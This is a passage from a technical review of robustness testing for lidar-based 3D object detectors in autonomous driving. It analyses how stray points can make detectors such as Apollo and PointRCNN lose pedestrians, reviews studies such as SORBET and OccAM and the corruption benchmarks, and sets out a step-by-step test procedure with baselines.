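In this example, a stray point up to 11 metres from a pedestrian can enter the calculation that determines whether the pedestrian is detected. The decoder's layers would extend this distance slightly.

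The receptive field limits which cells can affect an output, but cells near its edge usually have far less influence than those at its centre. In two stacked 3×3 layers, the central cell contributes to the output along nine paths and a corner cell along only one, and the imbalance grows with every layer. Each path's contribution depends on the learned weights, so finding the effect of a given stray point requires running the network.

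The 11-metre reach helps explain the results of the 2018 test. With ten evenly scattered points and ten obstacles, up to two frames in three would have a stray point inside the receptive field of some obstacle. With 1,000 points, each obstacle would have about 11 stray points in its field. So stray points would have commonly fallen inside receptive fields even in the series with the lowest violation rate, and most detections must have withstood them.

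### From cell scores to a lost obstacle

The network's output is a set of predictions for each cell, which Apollo turns into obstacles by fixed rules. The predictions include the probability that the cell belongs to an object (its "objectness"), the position of that object's centre, the object's height, the probability of each class, and a score called positiveness, which feeds into the confidence. Apollo then proceeds as follows:

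1. It draws an arrow from each cell to the cell where the predicted centre lies.
2. It groups all cells that these arrows connect. If the end points of two groups are adjacent, it can merge the groups into one candidate.
3. It drops empty cells and cells with an objectness below 0.5.
4. It averages the positiveness of the remaining cells to get the candidate's confidence, and averages their predicted heights.
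5. It removes points more than half a metre above the predicted height.
6. It discards candidates with a confidence below 0.1 or with fewer than three points.

Because of these cut-offs, a tiny change in one prediction can remove a whole obstacle. A distant pedestrian might have five points in two cells, with three in a cell whose objectness is 0.51 and two in a cell whose objectness is 0.6. If a stray point several metres away lowers the 0.51 to 0.49, the first cell drops out, only two points remain, and Apollo discards the pedestrian. The same change of 0.02 in a cell with an objectness of 0.9 would have no effect.

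The grouping can lose an obstacle even when every cell keeps a high objectness. Two pedestrians walking 60 centimetres apart have centres two or three cells from each other. If the predicted centre of one moves a cell or two towards the other, the two predicted centres become adjacent and Apollo may report one obstacle instead of two. The confidence cut-off is so low that it probably removes few obstacles that have passed the objectness test.

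So each step from an outside point to a missing obstacle is possible under the documented settings. The setting in the tested release and the size of the changes in the predictions remain unknown. The testers could have measured these changes by recording the objectness of the affected cells in both runs.

### Limits on the number of cells and points

Detectors that use voxels or pillars learn how to describe each cell from its points, whereas Apollo's 2018 network used fixed statistics. Apollo later adopted one of these detectors, PointPillars. For speed, such detectors often reserve memory for a fixed number of occupied cells and a fixed number of points in each. When a frame exceeds either limit, the software drops the excess cells or points, so a stray point can displace points from an object.

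If a detector keeps at most 12,000 pillars and a crowded frame fills 11,500, then 1,000 stray points that each occupy a new pillar raise the total to 12,500, and 500 pillars (4%) must be dropped. If these are chosen at random, a pedestrian who occupies three pillars has an 11.5% chance of losing at least one, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all three. If the frame fills only 8,000 pillars, the total stays under the limit, so the stray points cannot affect a detection in this way.

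The order of the points can matter too. Some software fills the places in the order the points arrive and ignores new pillars once the places run out. If a tester appends the stray points to the end of the file, they will have no effect because the software leaves them out. If they come first, or in the order a rotating sensor would have recorded them, they can displace pillars that contain real objects.

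A stray point has a weaker effect through the limit on points per cell. It has to be in the same cell as the object, for instance high above a pedestrian's head in the same pillar, and the cell has to be full. A pedestrian ten metres away returns about 370 points, or roughly 100 per pillar if the pillars are 16 centimetres wide. With a limit of 100 points, one stray point would displace about 1% of the points in its pillar. At 40 metres, the whole pedestrian returns only about 23 points, so the limit doesn't matter.

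### Sampling that favours isolated points

Point-based detectors commonly choose their sample of points by farthest-point sampling, which spreads it as evenly as possible over the scene:

1. Pick any point as the first member of the sample.
2. For every other point, find the distance to the nearest member.
3. Add the point for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the sample is full.

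The procedure tends to pick isolated points early. Once it has picked one point on a wall, it ranks the neighbouring points lower because they are close to a point already picked. A speck of dust five metres from every other point is picked before any point that is less than five metres from one already picked.

*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li) describes a detector of this type. Its network starts with 16,384 points from each frame and reduces them to 4,096, then 1,024, 256 and 64. It follows the structure of the earlier PointNet++, which uses farthest-point sampling at each reduction. The next table gives a calculated upper limit on how many of these places 1,000 isolated points could take, assuming that every stray point is farther from its neighbours than any real point is.

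The number of stray points that enter at the start depends on how the detector first selects points. If it picks 16,384 points at random from a KITTI frame of 120,000 points plus 1,000 stray ones, about 135 stray points get in. The last column is for the case where all 1,000 get in.

| Points in the sample | Stray share if 135 enter | Stray share if 1,000 enter |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.8% | 6% |
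| 4,096 | 3% | 24% |
| 1,024 | 13% | 98% |
| 256 | 53% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% |

The true shares would be lower, because real points at the edges of the scene or on tall buildings are isolated too, and many stray points would land near a surface. The first selection also probably draws on only part of each 360-degree sweep, because Shi and colleagues repeat points when a frame has fewer than 16,384, and a full sweep would have at least that many. Stray points outside that part would have no effect, while those inside it would have a much better chance of selection than 135 in 1,000.

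Even if stray points made up a large share of the smallest samples, the detector would not necessarily miss a pedestrian. The larger samples still contain points from the pedestrian, and the network later passes information from the small samples back to all 16,384 points. The small samples mainly supply information about the wider surroundings. Stray points would degrade that information first, and would most harm the detections that depend on it.

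### Attention and competing boxes

Some newer detectors use attention, in which the network updates each part of the scene with a weighted average of other parts. The weight of part j is

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(i)), summed over all parts i

where s(j) is a learned score for how relevant part j is. The weights add up to 1, so every additional part takes some weight from the others, at whatever distance it lies. In a scene with 10,000 parts, one stray part with an average score takes 0.01% of the weight, and 1,000 take 9%. If their scores are 3 higher than average, those 1,000 take 67%, because each counts 20 times as much as an ordinary part. Training should push the scores of isolated points down, but the formula itself sets no limit on their influence. Designers can limit it by restricting attention to a window around each part.

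"Attention" has a different meaning in Mask-Pillars, a detector introduced in Apollo 7.0. Mask-Pillars adds a module to PointPillars that learns a mask for each of three feature maps and uses it to strengthen important areas. This is meant to help find obstacles that have few points because they are distant or occluded. Apollo reports that mAP on KITTI rose from 60.1 to 62.1, though the scores for pedestrians fell by about one point. These figures come from ordinary frames and do not measure how stray points affect the mask. Users can switch between detectors in this version by editing a configuration file, so comparing them on the same noisy frames would be fairly easy.

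Finally, a point outside the region can affect which boxes the detector keeps. A detector usually proposes several boxes for each object and removes the surplus by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The outside point can make the detector lose an object at this step if it changes which box has the higher score or moves two boxes so that their overlap exceeds the threshold.

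PointRCNN applies suppression twice. It first deletes proposals whose IoU with a higher-scoring proposal, seen from above, is more than 0.8, and keeps the 100 best for refinement. After refinement, it uses a threshold of 0.01, so boxes that barely overlap count as duplicates. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes 60 centimetres square with a gap of 5 centimetres between them. If one box moves 7 centimetres towards the other, the boxes overlap by 2 centimetres, the IoU is 0.017, and the detector deletes the box with the lower score.

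Because the detector keeps only 100 proposals, stray points could also push out an object's proposal by creating enough false ones with high scores. Figures from Shi and colleagues suggest that this would rarely lose a car altogether. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the best 100 proposals covered 96.8% of the cars of moderate difficulty, and the best 50 still covered 96.0%. At a threshold of 0.7, going from 100 proposals to 50 reduced coverage from 74.8% to 40.3%. If false proposals took half the places, the detector would still have a box near almost every car, but the refinement would often have to start from a less accurate box.

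### How much detectors rely on points around an object

An outside point can affect a detection through any of these routes, but this does not show how much trained detectors depend on an object's surroundings. Experiments that change or remove those surroundings provide some evidence.

PointRCNN uses them deliberately. Before refining a proposed box, it enlarges the box and collects the points inside. Shi and colleagues varied the enlargement and measured the AP for cars on KITTI's validation frames:

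| Enlargement of the box | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| 0.5 m | 87.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| 1.0 m | 88.5 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 m | 86.8 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| 2.0 m | 86.5 | 76.6 | 75.5 |

Enlarging the box by one metre to include context raised AP by 1.8 points for easy cars and 7.4 for hard ones. Shi and colleagues explain that hard cars are often far away or partly hidden, so they have few points and the network relies more on the points around them. This is a concern for robustness because the detections with the least evidence of their own gain the most from their surroundings. Wider enlargements lowered the scores again, which Shi and colleagues attribute to points from other objects in the box. The experiment covers only the second stage, but background points already influence the proposals in the first stage through the receptive field.

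Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, developed a way to measure how much each point contributes to a detection. Their method, OccAM, divides the scene into cubes of 20 centimetres, removes a random selection of them and runs the detector on what is left. It repeats this 3,000 times, with the cubes in a new position each time. A point's importance is the average quality of the detection over all the runs in which the point was present:

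importance of point j = Σ S(i) × m(i, j) / Σ m(i, j), summed over the runs i

Here m(i, j) is 1 if point j was present in run i and 0 if not, and S(i) measures how well the detector found the original object again. S(i) is zero if no new box of the same class overlaps the original. Otherwise it is the product of the new box's confidence and three measures of how well its position, size and heading match the original's. A box with a confidence of 0.8 and a match of 0.9 on each measure would score about 0.58.

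For PointPillars on KITTI, the most important point lay inside the object's true box in 90.0% of correct detections. KITTI's boxes for cars leave out the side mirrors, and when Schinagl and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, the figure rose to 97.2%. So the strongest evidence for an object nearly always comes from the object itself, as it should. For pedestrians, the strongest evidence was the outline of the head and shoulders.

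But the position of the strongest point does not show how much the weaker points contribute together. In a second test, Schinagl and colleagues removed the points inside each box step by step. Neither the confidence nor the overlap with the original box fell to zero, even when the box was empty. PointPillars also produced some boxes in places that had never contained points. Using the importance maps, they traced these boxes to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground, like those left when an object blocks the laser.

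An object casts a shadow in the point cloud because the laser cannot reach the ground behind it, and the detector can use this shadow as evidence of the object. This suggests a weakness in tests that scatter random points without regard to the laser's path, since some of the points will land in shadows. These points count as irrelevant perturbations, but a sensor could not have recorded them behind a solid object. Some of the obstacles that Apollo lost in 2018 may have disappeared because points filled their shadows, which would make those failures less relevant to real driving.

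OccAM's results do not directly measure the risk from stray points, because the method removes points and never adds any. It also keeps only about 15% of the cubes at a distance of 25 metres, so it measures a point's importance when most of the scene is missing. The surroundings may matter less in a complete frame. Schinagl and colleagues did not report how importance falls with distance from the box. Their results establish that the surroundings contribute, but a tester has to add points five or fifty metres away to find out whether points at those distances matter.

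### What cropping to the region would close

The most direct remedy is to delete all points outside the ROI before any other step. In Apollo's documentation this corresponds to setting `use_full_cloud` to false. Its effect on each route follows from the way the detectors work:

| Route | Effect of cropping first | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Grid features and convolutions | Outside points no longer enter any cell | Points inside the ROI, and the leak along its edge |
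| Limits on cells and points | Outside points no longer take up places | Competition among points inside the ROI |
| Farthest-point sampling | Isolated outside points can no longer join the sample | Isolated points above the road |
| Attention | Outside parts no longer take any weight | Stray parts inside the ROI |
| Suppression of boxes | Outside points no longer create or move boxes | Overlap between boxes inside the ROI |

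The point cloud has to be cropped to the ROI before any other processing. If a detector like PointRCNN selects its 16,384 points and then crops, stray points outside the ROI have already displaced real ones inside it. Removing only the boxes outside the ROI after detection would not stop outside points from affecting detections inside it. For example, a false box just beyond the kerb could still suppress a pedestrian's box just inside it.

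Cropping does not remove stray points inside the ROI. The ROI is an area on a flat map, so the filter keeps points from raindrops and insects at any height above the road. Stray points inside the ROI are also the most likely to be near a road user.

Cropping the point cloud to the ROI can also remove things that the car needs to detect. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement is outside the ROI until they step onto the road, so a strict crop removes all of their points from the network's input. Errors in the car's estimate of its own position have a similar effect. A one-degree error in the estimated heading shifts the edge of the ROI by almost 90 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. Apollo's filter has a setting, zero by default, that extends the ROI beyond the mapped edge. A margin of two metres would keep many waiting pedestrians in the network's input, but it would also let in every stray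 point within two metres of the road.

Finally, cropping removes surroundings that the network may have learned to use. If the network was trained on full point clouds, an empty area beyond the kerb is unfamiliar input, and objects near the edge lose some of the context that helped PointRCNN most with hard cases. Developers would probably have to retrain the network on cropped frames to tell whether cropping does more good than harm.

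## Metamorphic tests since 2019 and how to judge a violation

Since the Apollo test, at least half a dozen research teams have compared lidar software's output on original and altered frames. Most of them altered the road users, so their results are weak evidence on whether a stray point beside a building can make a detector miss a pedestrian. SORBET, the most informative study on this question, shifted every point in a frame by up to two centimetres and, in a separate test, only the points on objects. Shifting the whole frame changed more detections, so background points probably matter. But 2.5% of Apollo's detections also changed when the testers removed at most a point or two, and some of those changes may be run-to-run variation.

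### What the other tests change

In *LiRTest* (2022), Guo, Feng and Chen created follow-up frames with affine and weather operators. An affine operator moves, rotates, stretches or shears a set of points, and the predicted box should change to match. A weather operator imitates conditions such as rain or fog, and the boxes should stay where they were. The tests exposed errors in several 3D detectors. Simulated weather alters points on a car as well as points outside objects, so if a detector no longer finds the car, a tester cannot blame the background alone.

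Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MetaLiDAR*, tested five detectors with three relations about what should happen when the tester changes a road user. They found 181,547 inconsistent behaviours. This total grows with every frame, object and detector in the test, so calculating a violation rate also requires the number of comparisons.

In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) mutated real scans under rules that keep them realistic. They generated more than 50,000 test inputs for five lidar systems and report a low rate of false positives (flagged failures that were not real). According to *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), the mutations were semantic and the task was segmentation, which assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. A failure in that task is a group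 of mislabelled points, which does not directly correspond to a missed pedestrian.

Tests that insert objects come closer to measuring robustness to irrelevant points. If a tester adds a parked car at the roadside, where it hides nothing, the detector should still find a cyclist across the road. *TauLiM*, by Lin, Liu and Zhang, inserts objects into lidar scans to produce test data, and *MultiTest* (2024) does the same for software that combines several sensors. But the added points form a realistic object, and a detector that handles a whole parked car well may still react badly to ten loose points.

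None of these tests appears to isolate loose points outside objects as Zhou and Sun did in 2018.

### SORBET's shifts of up to two centimetres

Pham and colleagues built SORBET to test whether a lidar's ordinary inaccuracy can change a detector's output. The latest version of their study, *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, appeared in 2025. Specifications for common lidars give an accuracy of 2 to 10 centimetres, and they used 2 centimetres as the limit for their main tests.

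They ran five detectors on 3,769 KITTI frames: PointPillars, PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN (a voxel-based detector that refines its boxes in a second stage), TED (a 2023 detector from near the top of KITTI's ranking) and the segmentation network of Apollo 5.5. The 15 perturbations fall into four groups:

- They shifted points by up to 2 centimetres. In some tests they shifted the whole frame, in others only the points on labelled objects, and in others all of an object's points in the same direction.
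- They removed one point in 10,000.
- They imitated a change of colour by removing 60% of an object's points, roughly a change from white to black, or by adding 67%.
- They shifted the points on distant objects further, by 2.5 centimetres up to 30 metres away, 4 centimetres up to 60 metres and 8 centimetres beyond that.

The testers call removing one point in 10,000 a "false positive" test because a sensor manual gives that as the rate of spurious points. But they simulate spurious points by deleting points, so the test never adds any.

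The next table gives the number of detections that changed as a share of the objects found in the unchanged frames. The testers drew the shifts from a normal distribution.

| Detector | Objects found, unchanged frames | Whole frame shifted | Objects only shifted | Objects shifted one way | 60% of object points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 13,296 | 6.1% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
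| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 13.9% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11,908 | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| TED | 13,064 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 9,777 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 20.1% |

These percentages include gains as well as losses, although the study sometimes describes them as a fall in the number of detected objects. When the testers added points to objects, detection improved slightly, yet the figure for PointRCNN was 13.2%. The measure therefore probably counts every object that the detector found in only one of the two runs. When 60% of an object's points are removed, most of the changes must be losses, but with a two-centimetre shift, gains could make up a large part of them.

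The table is also a poor guide to which detector is safest for pedestrians. TED looks most robust, but TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which return more points than pedestrians do. The results for the other detectors merge all classes, and about 81% of the labelled objects are vehicles, so a detector could lose many pedestrians without much effect on its total.

Pham and colleagues also report an amplification effect. Among boxes that moved more than 10 centimetres, the median movement was five to eight times the maximum point shift of 2 centimetres. This 10-centimetre cutoff guarantees a ratio of at least five, so the median overstates how far a typical box moves. When they shifted the whole frame with normal noise, only 4.5% of PointPillars' objects moved more than 10 centimetres, compared with 19.1% for PointRCNN and 16.0% for Apollo.

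### Whole-frame noise and context points

For all five detectors, shifting the whole frame changed more detections than shifting the objects alone. With PointPillars, the number of changes rose from 391 to 816. Pham and colleagues suggest that points outside a box also influence the detection, which agrees with the evidence from PointRCNN and OccAM that detectors use an object's surroundings.

A single background point must have little influence. Points on objects make up less than 1.5% of a frame, so adding noise to the whole frame moves at least 65 times as many points as adding it to objects alone, but only doubles the number of changes. If the effects simply add up, a point on an object matters on average about 60 times as much as a background point. A background point ten centimetres from a pedestrian probably matters much more than one on a distant wall.

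Some of the difference may come from points that a reader would not call background. KITTI's boxes leave out car mirrors, and labels never fit perfectly, so a few of the points "outside" belong to the object. The ground under a car's wheels is also outside the box. Whole-frame noise moves these points along with the distant ones, so SORBET's comparison cannot show how far from an object a point can be and still affect detection. To find out, testers could shift only the points outside the boxes, then only those more than one metre from any box, then five, then twenty.

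The contrast is much stronger with uniformly distributed noise, but it is probably not evidence about context. Shifting the whole frame changed 9.6% of PointPillars' detections, while shifting only the objects changed none of 13,296. Voxel R-CNN and TED also showed no changes. These zeros are suspicious because normally distributed noise with the same two-centimetre limit changed 391 detections. The uniform version probably moved very few object points or barely moved them.

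### From shifted boxes to predicted paths

A car also uses each road user's recent positions to predict where they will go. To test how detection errors affect these predictions, Pham and colleagues took typical and extreme values from the position errors for objects within ten metres and added them to correct position histories, either in every frame or in every third frame. In another test they repeated an object's previous position once, to imitate a frame in which the detector had missed the object.

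They ran Trajectron++, a research model, on 150 nuScenes scenes, and Apollo's predictor in a simulator. The simulator tests used a single scenario, in which another car drove alongside for ten seconds, and they repeated each simulation twenty times. They regarded a sideways error of more than 0.935 metres as likely to affect the car's planning, because an error that large would make a car of average width in the middle of its lane appear to cross the line.

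Most errors had little effect. Trajectron++ was off by less than 16 centimetres on average when the histories contained position errors, and Apollo's average sideways error was below 30 centimetres. The effect was much larger in the worst 1% of cases. In one case, Trajectron++ placed a car on the pavement, with a final error of 8.63 metres, but the testers had first introduced a position error of 5.9 metres. That is far more than the 2.3 metres they give elsewhere as the largest shift of a detected object.

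The Apollo results are hard to trust because larger errors did not lead to larger effects. The following figures are average sideways errors in the worst 1% of cases, with the same position error in every frame:

| Position error, sideways and along the road | Trajectron++ | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 m and 0.02 m | 0.06 m | 0.79 m |
| 0.34 m and 0.58 m | 0.34 m | 0.31 m |
| 5.90 m and 3.16 m | 5.91 m | 0.01 m |

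If every past position moves by the same amount, the speed and direction stay the same and Trajectron++ moves its predicted path by that amount too, as expected. In Apollo, an error of six centimetres had a far greater effect than one of almost six metres. Pham and colleagues mention that Apollo's predictions fluctuated considerably between runs, so they repeated the simulations and kept only runs with similar timing. Without a comparison between two sets of unchanged simulations, readers cannot tell how much of the 0.79 metres comes from the six-centimetre error. The same doubt applies to the study's most striking result, a 25.6-fold increase in the final error, which seems to come from a position error of 3 centimetres and a final error of 77 centimetres.

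The missed-frame test is the most relevant to stray points, because it imitates the kind of failure found in 2018. Repeating one position gave Trajectron++ an average sideways error of 1.82 metres, and a final error of 9.77 metres in the worst 1% of cases. These figures probably overstate the effect on a real car. The annotated frames of nuScenes are half a second apart, so if the histories used these frames, a car travelling at 10 metres a second would appear 5 metres behind its true position. With a lidar that turns ten times a second, the car would appear only 1 metre behind, and a tracker would normally fill the gap by assuming that the car had kept moving.

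The errors also had a limited effect on driving. In some simulations Apollo made brief, unnecessary stops, which delayed the car but did not change its planned path.

### Different output from identical input

A detector can give different boxes for the same frame on different runs, even though its weights stay the same. One cause is that some detectors begin by picking a random sample of points. Another is that graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. The differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can push an object whose confidence is right at the cut-off above or below it.

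Pham and colleagues ran each detector five times on the same frames. PointPillars gave identical results every time, but PointRCNN's results differed by four to seven objects out of about 13,000, or roughly 0.05%. They used the median of the five runs for both PointRCNN and Apollo, which suggests that Apollo's results varied too, but they don't report by how much.

SORBET's two weakest perturbations help to fill this gap, because they changed so little that they almost serve as a control:

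| Detector | Changes after removing one object point in 10,000 | Changes after uniform noise on objects only |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0 | 0 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 0 | 0 |
| TED | 0 | 0 |
| PointRCNN | 17 | 20 |
| Apollo 5.5 | 245 | 379 |

Three detectors showed no change in either test. The other two are those for which the testers had to take medians over repeated runs. Apollo's 245 changes were 2.5% of its detections. In the same test, 1,510 of its boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres, compared with 1,924 when the testers shifted the entire frame. So at least three quarters of Apollo's large box movements under whole-frame noise might have occurred with almost no noise.

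Pham and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that Apollo combines a confidence score over all the points in a region, so losing a single point can push an object below the cut-off. This is possible, especially for a distant pedestrian with only three or four points, but it doesn't easily explain how many boxes moved. If the objects hold 1.5% of a frame's points, about 1,650, then removing one in 10,000 means losing one point every sixth frame, or about 620 in the whole test, which is less than half the number of boxes that moved. The testers may have removed more, since they mention up to two points per frame. Running Apollo repeatedly on unchanged frames and publishing the spread of results would show which explanation is right.

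If run-to-run variation caused all 245 changes, a test like the one in 2018 would produce many false alarms. If each change occurred in a different frame, 6.5% of the 3,769 frames would be affected. If half of the changes were losses, the number of obstacles would fall in about 3.3% of frames, which is more than the 2.7% that Zhou and Sun found with ten added points. This makes the lack of a control in the 2018 test more serious, but it doesn't show that the ten points were harmless, because the two figures come from different versions of Apollo and different recordings.

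When rates are small, even a control run may not show whether the added points have an effect. Suppose the obstacle count falls in 1.5% of 1,000 frames when the tester changes nothing, and in 2.7% of 1,000 frames when the tester adds ten points. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.5. The tester would need roughly 2,200 independent frames in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

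Fixing the random seed and forcing the processor to sum numbers in a set order would make repeated runs on the same frame identical, but chance can still affect the comparison between a changed and an unchanged frame. If a detector samples points at random, adding one point can change which of the other points it picks, even with the same seed. The new sample can then change the result, just as a different seed could without the added point. Testers therefore need to run both frames with several seeds.

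### When a violation is not a failure

Even a violation that occurs in every run may not be a defect. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, describes treating an uncertain relation as a hypothesis, since a violation may reveal that the tester has misunderstood the software. Relations drafted by ChatGPT can also produce violations that aren't defects. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists several for vehicle perception, including that a detector should still find partly hidden objects. If only a pedestrian's hand is visible, missing the pedestrian breaks this relation but is hardly a fault. Another relation, that changing the background should not affect detection, is close to the one Zhou and Sun used. It also needs the condition that the new background doesn't hide anything.

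Some genuine violations pose little danger. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) derived seven transformations from defects that industry experts had described in interviews. They ran half a million tests on five lidar detectors and two datasets. Judged by IoU, about 48,000 tests failed, or just under 10%. They then counted only cases in which a road user's box had shifted out of the lane the car was expected to follow, which left 342. The purpose of the method is to leave few enough cases for a team to examine by hand, as it did here.

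The 342 cases are a sensible place to start, but the others may not be safe. Uber's system did not place Elaine Herzberg in the test car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. A test limited to the car's lane would have missed errors in her position while the car could still have stopped comfortably. For pedestrians and cyclists, testers should include anyone who could reach the lane before the car arrives. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 6 metres in four seconds, so the test area has to extend well beyond the kerb.

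Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to filter out false alarms when testing Apollo's driving. They began with deliberately unrealistic simulations in which obstacles could suddenly appear or disappear. Many crashes in such simulations are not evidence of a software fault, because no car can avoid an obstacle that appears one metre ahead. A relation between two simulations can help separate these unavoidable crashes from genuine failures. For example, a tester could repeat a crash with the obstacle farther away. If the car still hits it despite having ample room to stop, the failure is probably genuine.

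The same approach works for stray points. After the detector misses a pedestrian, the tester makes further changes that should have predictable effects. Removing the added points should bring the detection back, and moving them farther away should do no more harm than leaving them in place. Zhang used a similar idea with Apollo's camera software. If changing the brightness around an obstacle makes the software miss it, extending the changed area closer to the obstacle should not make the software find it again. Neural networks do not always respond so regularly, so one exception proves little. But if the detection comes and goes regardless of where the points are, run-to-run variation or a detection right at the cut-off is a more likely cause than the points.

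### A sound test, step by step

A better test of stray points needs no new technology. The following procedure uses labelled frames where they exist and also works without labels.

1. *Write down what counts as a loss before running anything.* *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) lists choices that affect the outcome, including matching criteria, the treatment of hidden objects, the area relevant to safety and the handling of time and probability. The tester should also record the confidence cut-off and whether the software crops the frame before detection.

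2. *Run every unchanged frame several times.* Ten runs would do for a first test. They give each object a detection rate, which is 100% for a clear car and perhaps 60% for a distant pedestrian. The tester can then split the ten runs into two halves and compare them as if one half contained added points. Any "losses" in this dummy test are the baseline.

3. *Add the points and check that a lidar could have recorded them.* For each added point, the tester finds the pulse that the sensor fired in that direction. If the pulse originally returned from something nearer, the new point lies behind a surface and has to go. If it returned from something farther away, the new point replaces the old one in single-return mode. If it returned from nothing, the tester can simply add the point. Results for a pedestrian who loses points in this way belong in a separate group.

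4. *Run the changed frame as often as the unchanged one.* The tester should use several sets of random points for each frame, because a single set may happen to miss or hit a sensitive spot.

5. *Match the boxes one by one.* Each box from the unchanged frame gets at most one partner in the changed frame, and the pairing should minimise the total distance between partners. Otherwise two pedestrians walking side by side could both end up with the same partner. A loose limit is best for deciding whether an object has vanished. Pham and colleagues used an IoU of 0.25 to keep track of objects whose boxes had moved. A stricter limit would count a pedestrian's slightly shifted box as a loss, although the car still has a box to avoid. Boxes that move or change class need their own counts.

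6. *Count losses and gains separately, for each class and distance.* The loss rate is the number of lost objects divided by the number found in the unchanged frame, which keeps the more numerous cars from looking more fragile than they are. Labels help here, because they show whether a lost box contained a real object.

7. *Subtract the baseline and estimate the uncertainty.* Frames from the same drive are not independent, so the tester should resample whole drives instead of single frames when calculating an interval.

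A made-up result for 1,000 pedestrians between 20 and 40 metres away shows how the last two steps work:

| Comparison | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged with unchanged | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Unchanged with 100 added points | 30 | 27 | −3 |

The total falls by only three, but the points caused about 18 more losses and about 16 more gains per 1,000 pedestrians than the baseline. If the pedestrians were independent, the 95% interval for the extra losses would run from about 5 to 31. The gains also need checking against the labels, because a newly found "pedestrian" may be a cluster of stray points.

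The final step is to repeat the test with the points at different distances from the objects, for example within 2 metres, from 2 to 10, and beyond 10. If the extra losses occur only within 2 metres, developers need to deal with clutter at the kerb. If they still occur beyond 10 metres, the detector has the fault Zhou and Sun illustrated with the distant insect.

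## Benchmarks with artificial noise, random and worst-case

*Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (Qu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shifted every point in nuScenes frames by a random amount. Four detectors kept an mAP of about 67 at the weakest noise setting and fell to about 1 at the strongest. This is a poor measure of robustness to stray points, because the noise moves the points on a pedestrian as well as the points around them. Most noise tests have the same limitation. A few compare noise on the whole frame with noise on the objects alone, and on nuScenes the noise outside the objects also seems to reduce accuracy.

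### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark is a labelled dataset to which testers add artificial noise or weather at set strengths. They usually take a detector trained on clean frames, run it on corrupted copies of unseen frames, and score its boxes against the original labels. They then measure how far this score falls below the detector's score on the same frames without corruption.

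The main benchmarks for lidar detectors date from 2022 and 2023. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong et al., 2023) introduced KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. These cover 27 corruptions of lidar and camera data, at strengths from 1 to 5, according to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu et al., 2026). *Robo3D* (Kong et al., 2023) includes fog, snow, missing beams and interference between lidars. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li et al., 2022) covers weather and random noise.

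On nuScenes-C, simulated fog lowered the mAP of CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, by an average of 15.5 points across the five strength levels. The levels are not calibrated in physical units such as metres of visibility, so readers cannot tell how thick real fog would have to be to cause the same drop.

Robo3D summarises the results as a resilience rate, the average share of its clean score that a detector keeps:

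resilience = (1/N) × Σ mAP(i) / mAP(clean), summed over the N corruptions i

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* that BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar with cameras, kept an average of 91.9% of its score across six heavy lidar corruptions. It kept 98% when echoes were incomplete, but only 85% under interference from other lidars.

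Labels let testers measure recall and precision at every noise strength, whereas consistency tests cannot show whether a lost box ever contained a real object. However, the noise tables of Song, Qu and Ding and their colleagues report AP or mAP instead of recall. AP can fall even when the detector loses no real objects, because it also falls when noise creates false boxes, moves boxes too far from the labels, or gives false boxes higher confidence than true ones. A check of the relation O ⊆ O′ ignores extra boxes, so the two kinds of test can rate the same detector differently.

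Averaging over classes loses even more information. nuScenes has ten classes, and FSHNet, one of the detectors in Qu's test, has an AP of 89.3 for pedestrians on clean frames, so pedestrians contribute about 8.9 points to its mAP of 68.1. If its mAP fell by 8 points, every class could have gotten slightly worse, or the AP for pedestrians could have fallen by 90% while the other classes stayed the same.

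### What each kind of noise changes

The names of the corruptions are a poor guide to which points they affect. The following table lists the corruptions that most resemble stray points. Their details vary between benchmarks.

| Corruption | What the tester does | Effect on an object's own points |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Adds points at random positions in the scene | None |
| Gaussian noise | Shifts every point by a distance drawn from a bell curve | All of them move |
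| Uniform noise | Shifts every point, with all shifts up to a limit equally likely | All of them move |
| Impulse noise | Shifts a small share of the points by a comparatively large step | A few may move |
| Crosstalk | Gives a small share of the points a false position, as if the sensor had picked up another lidar's pulses | A few may move |
| Local noise | Applies noise only to points on labelled objects | Some or all of them move |

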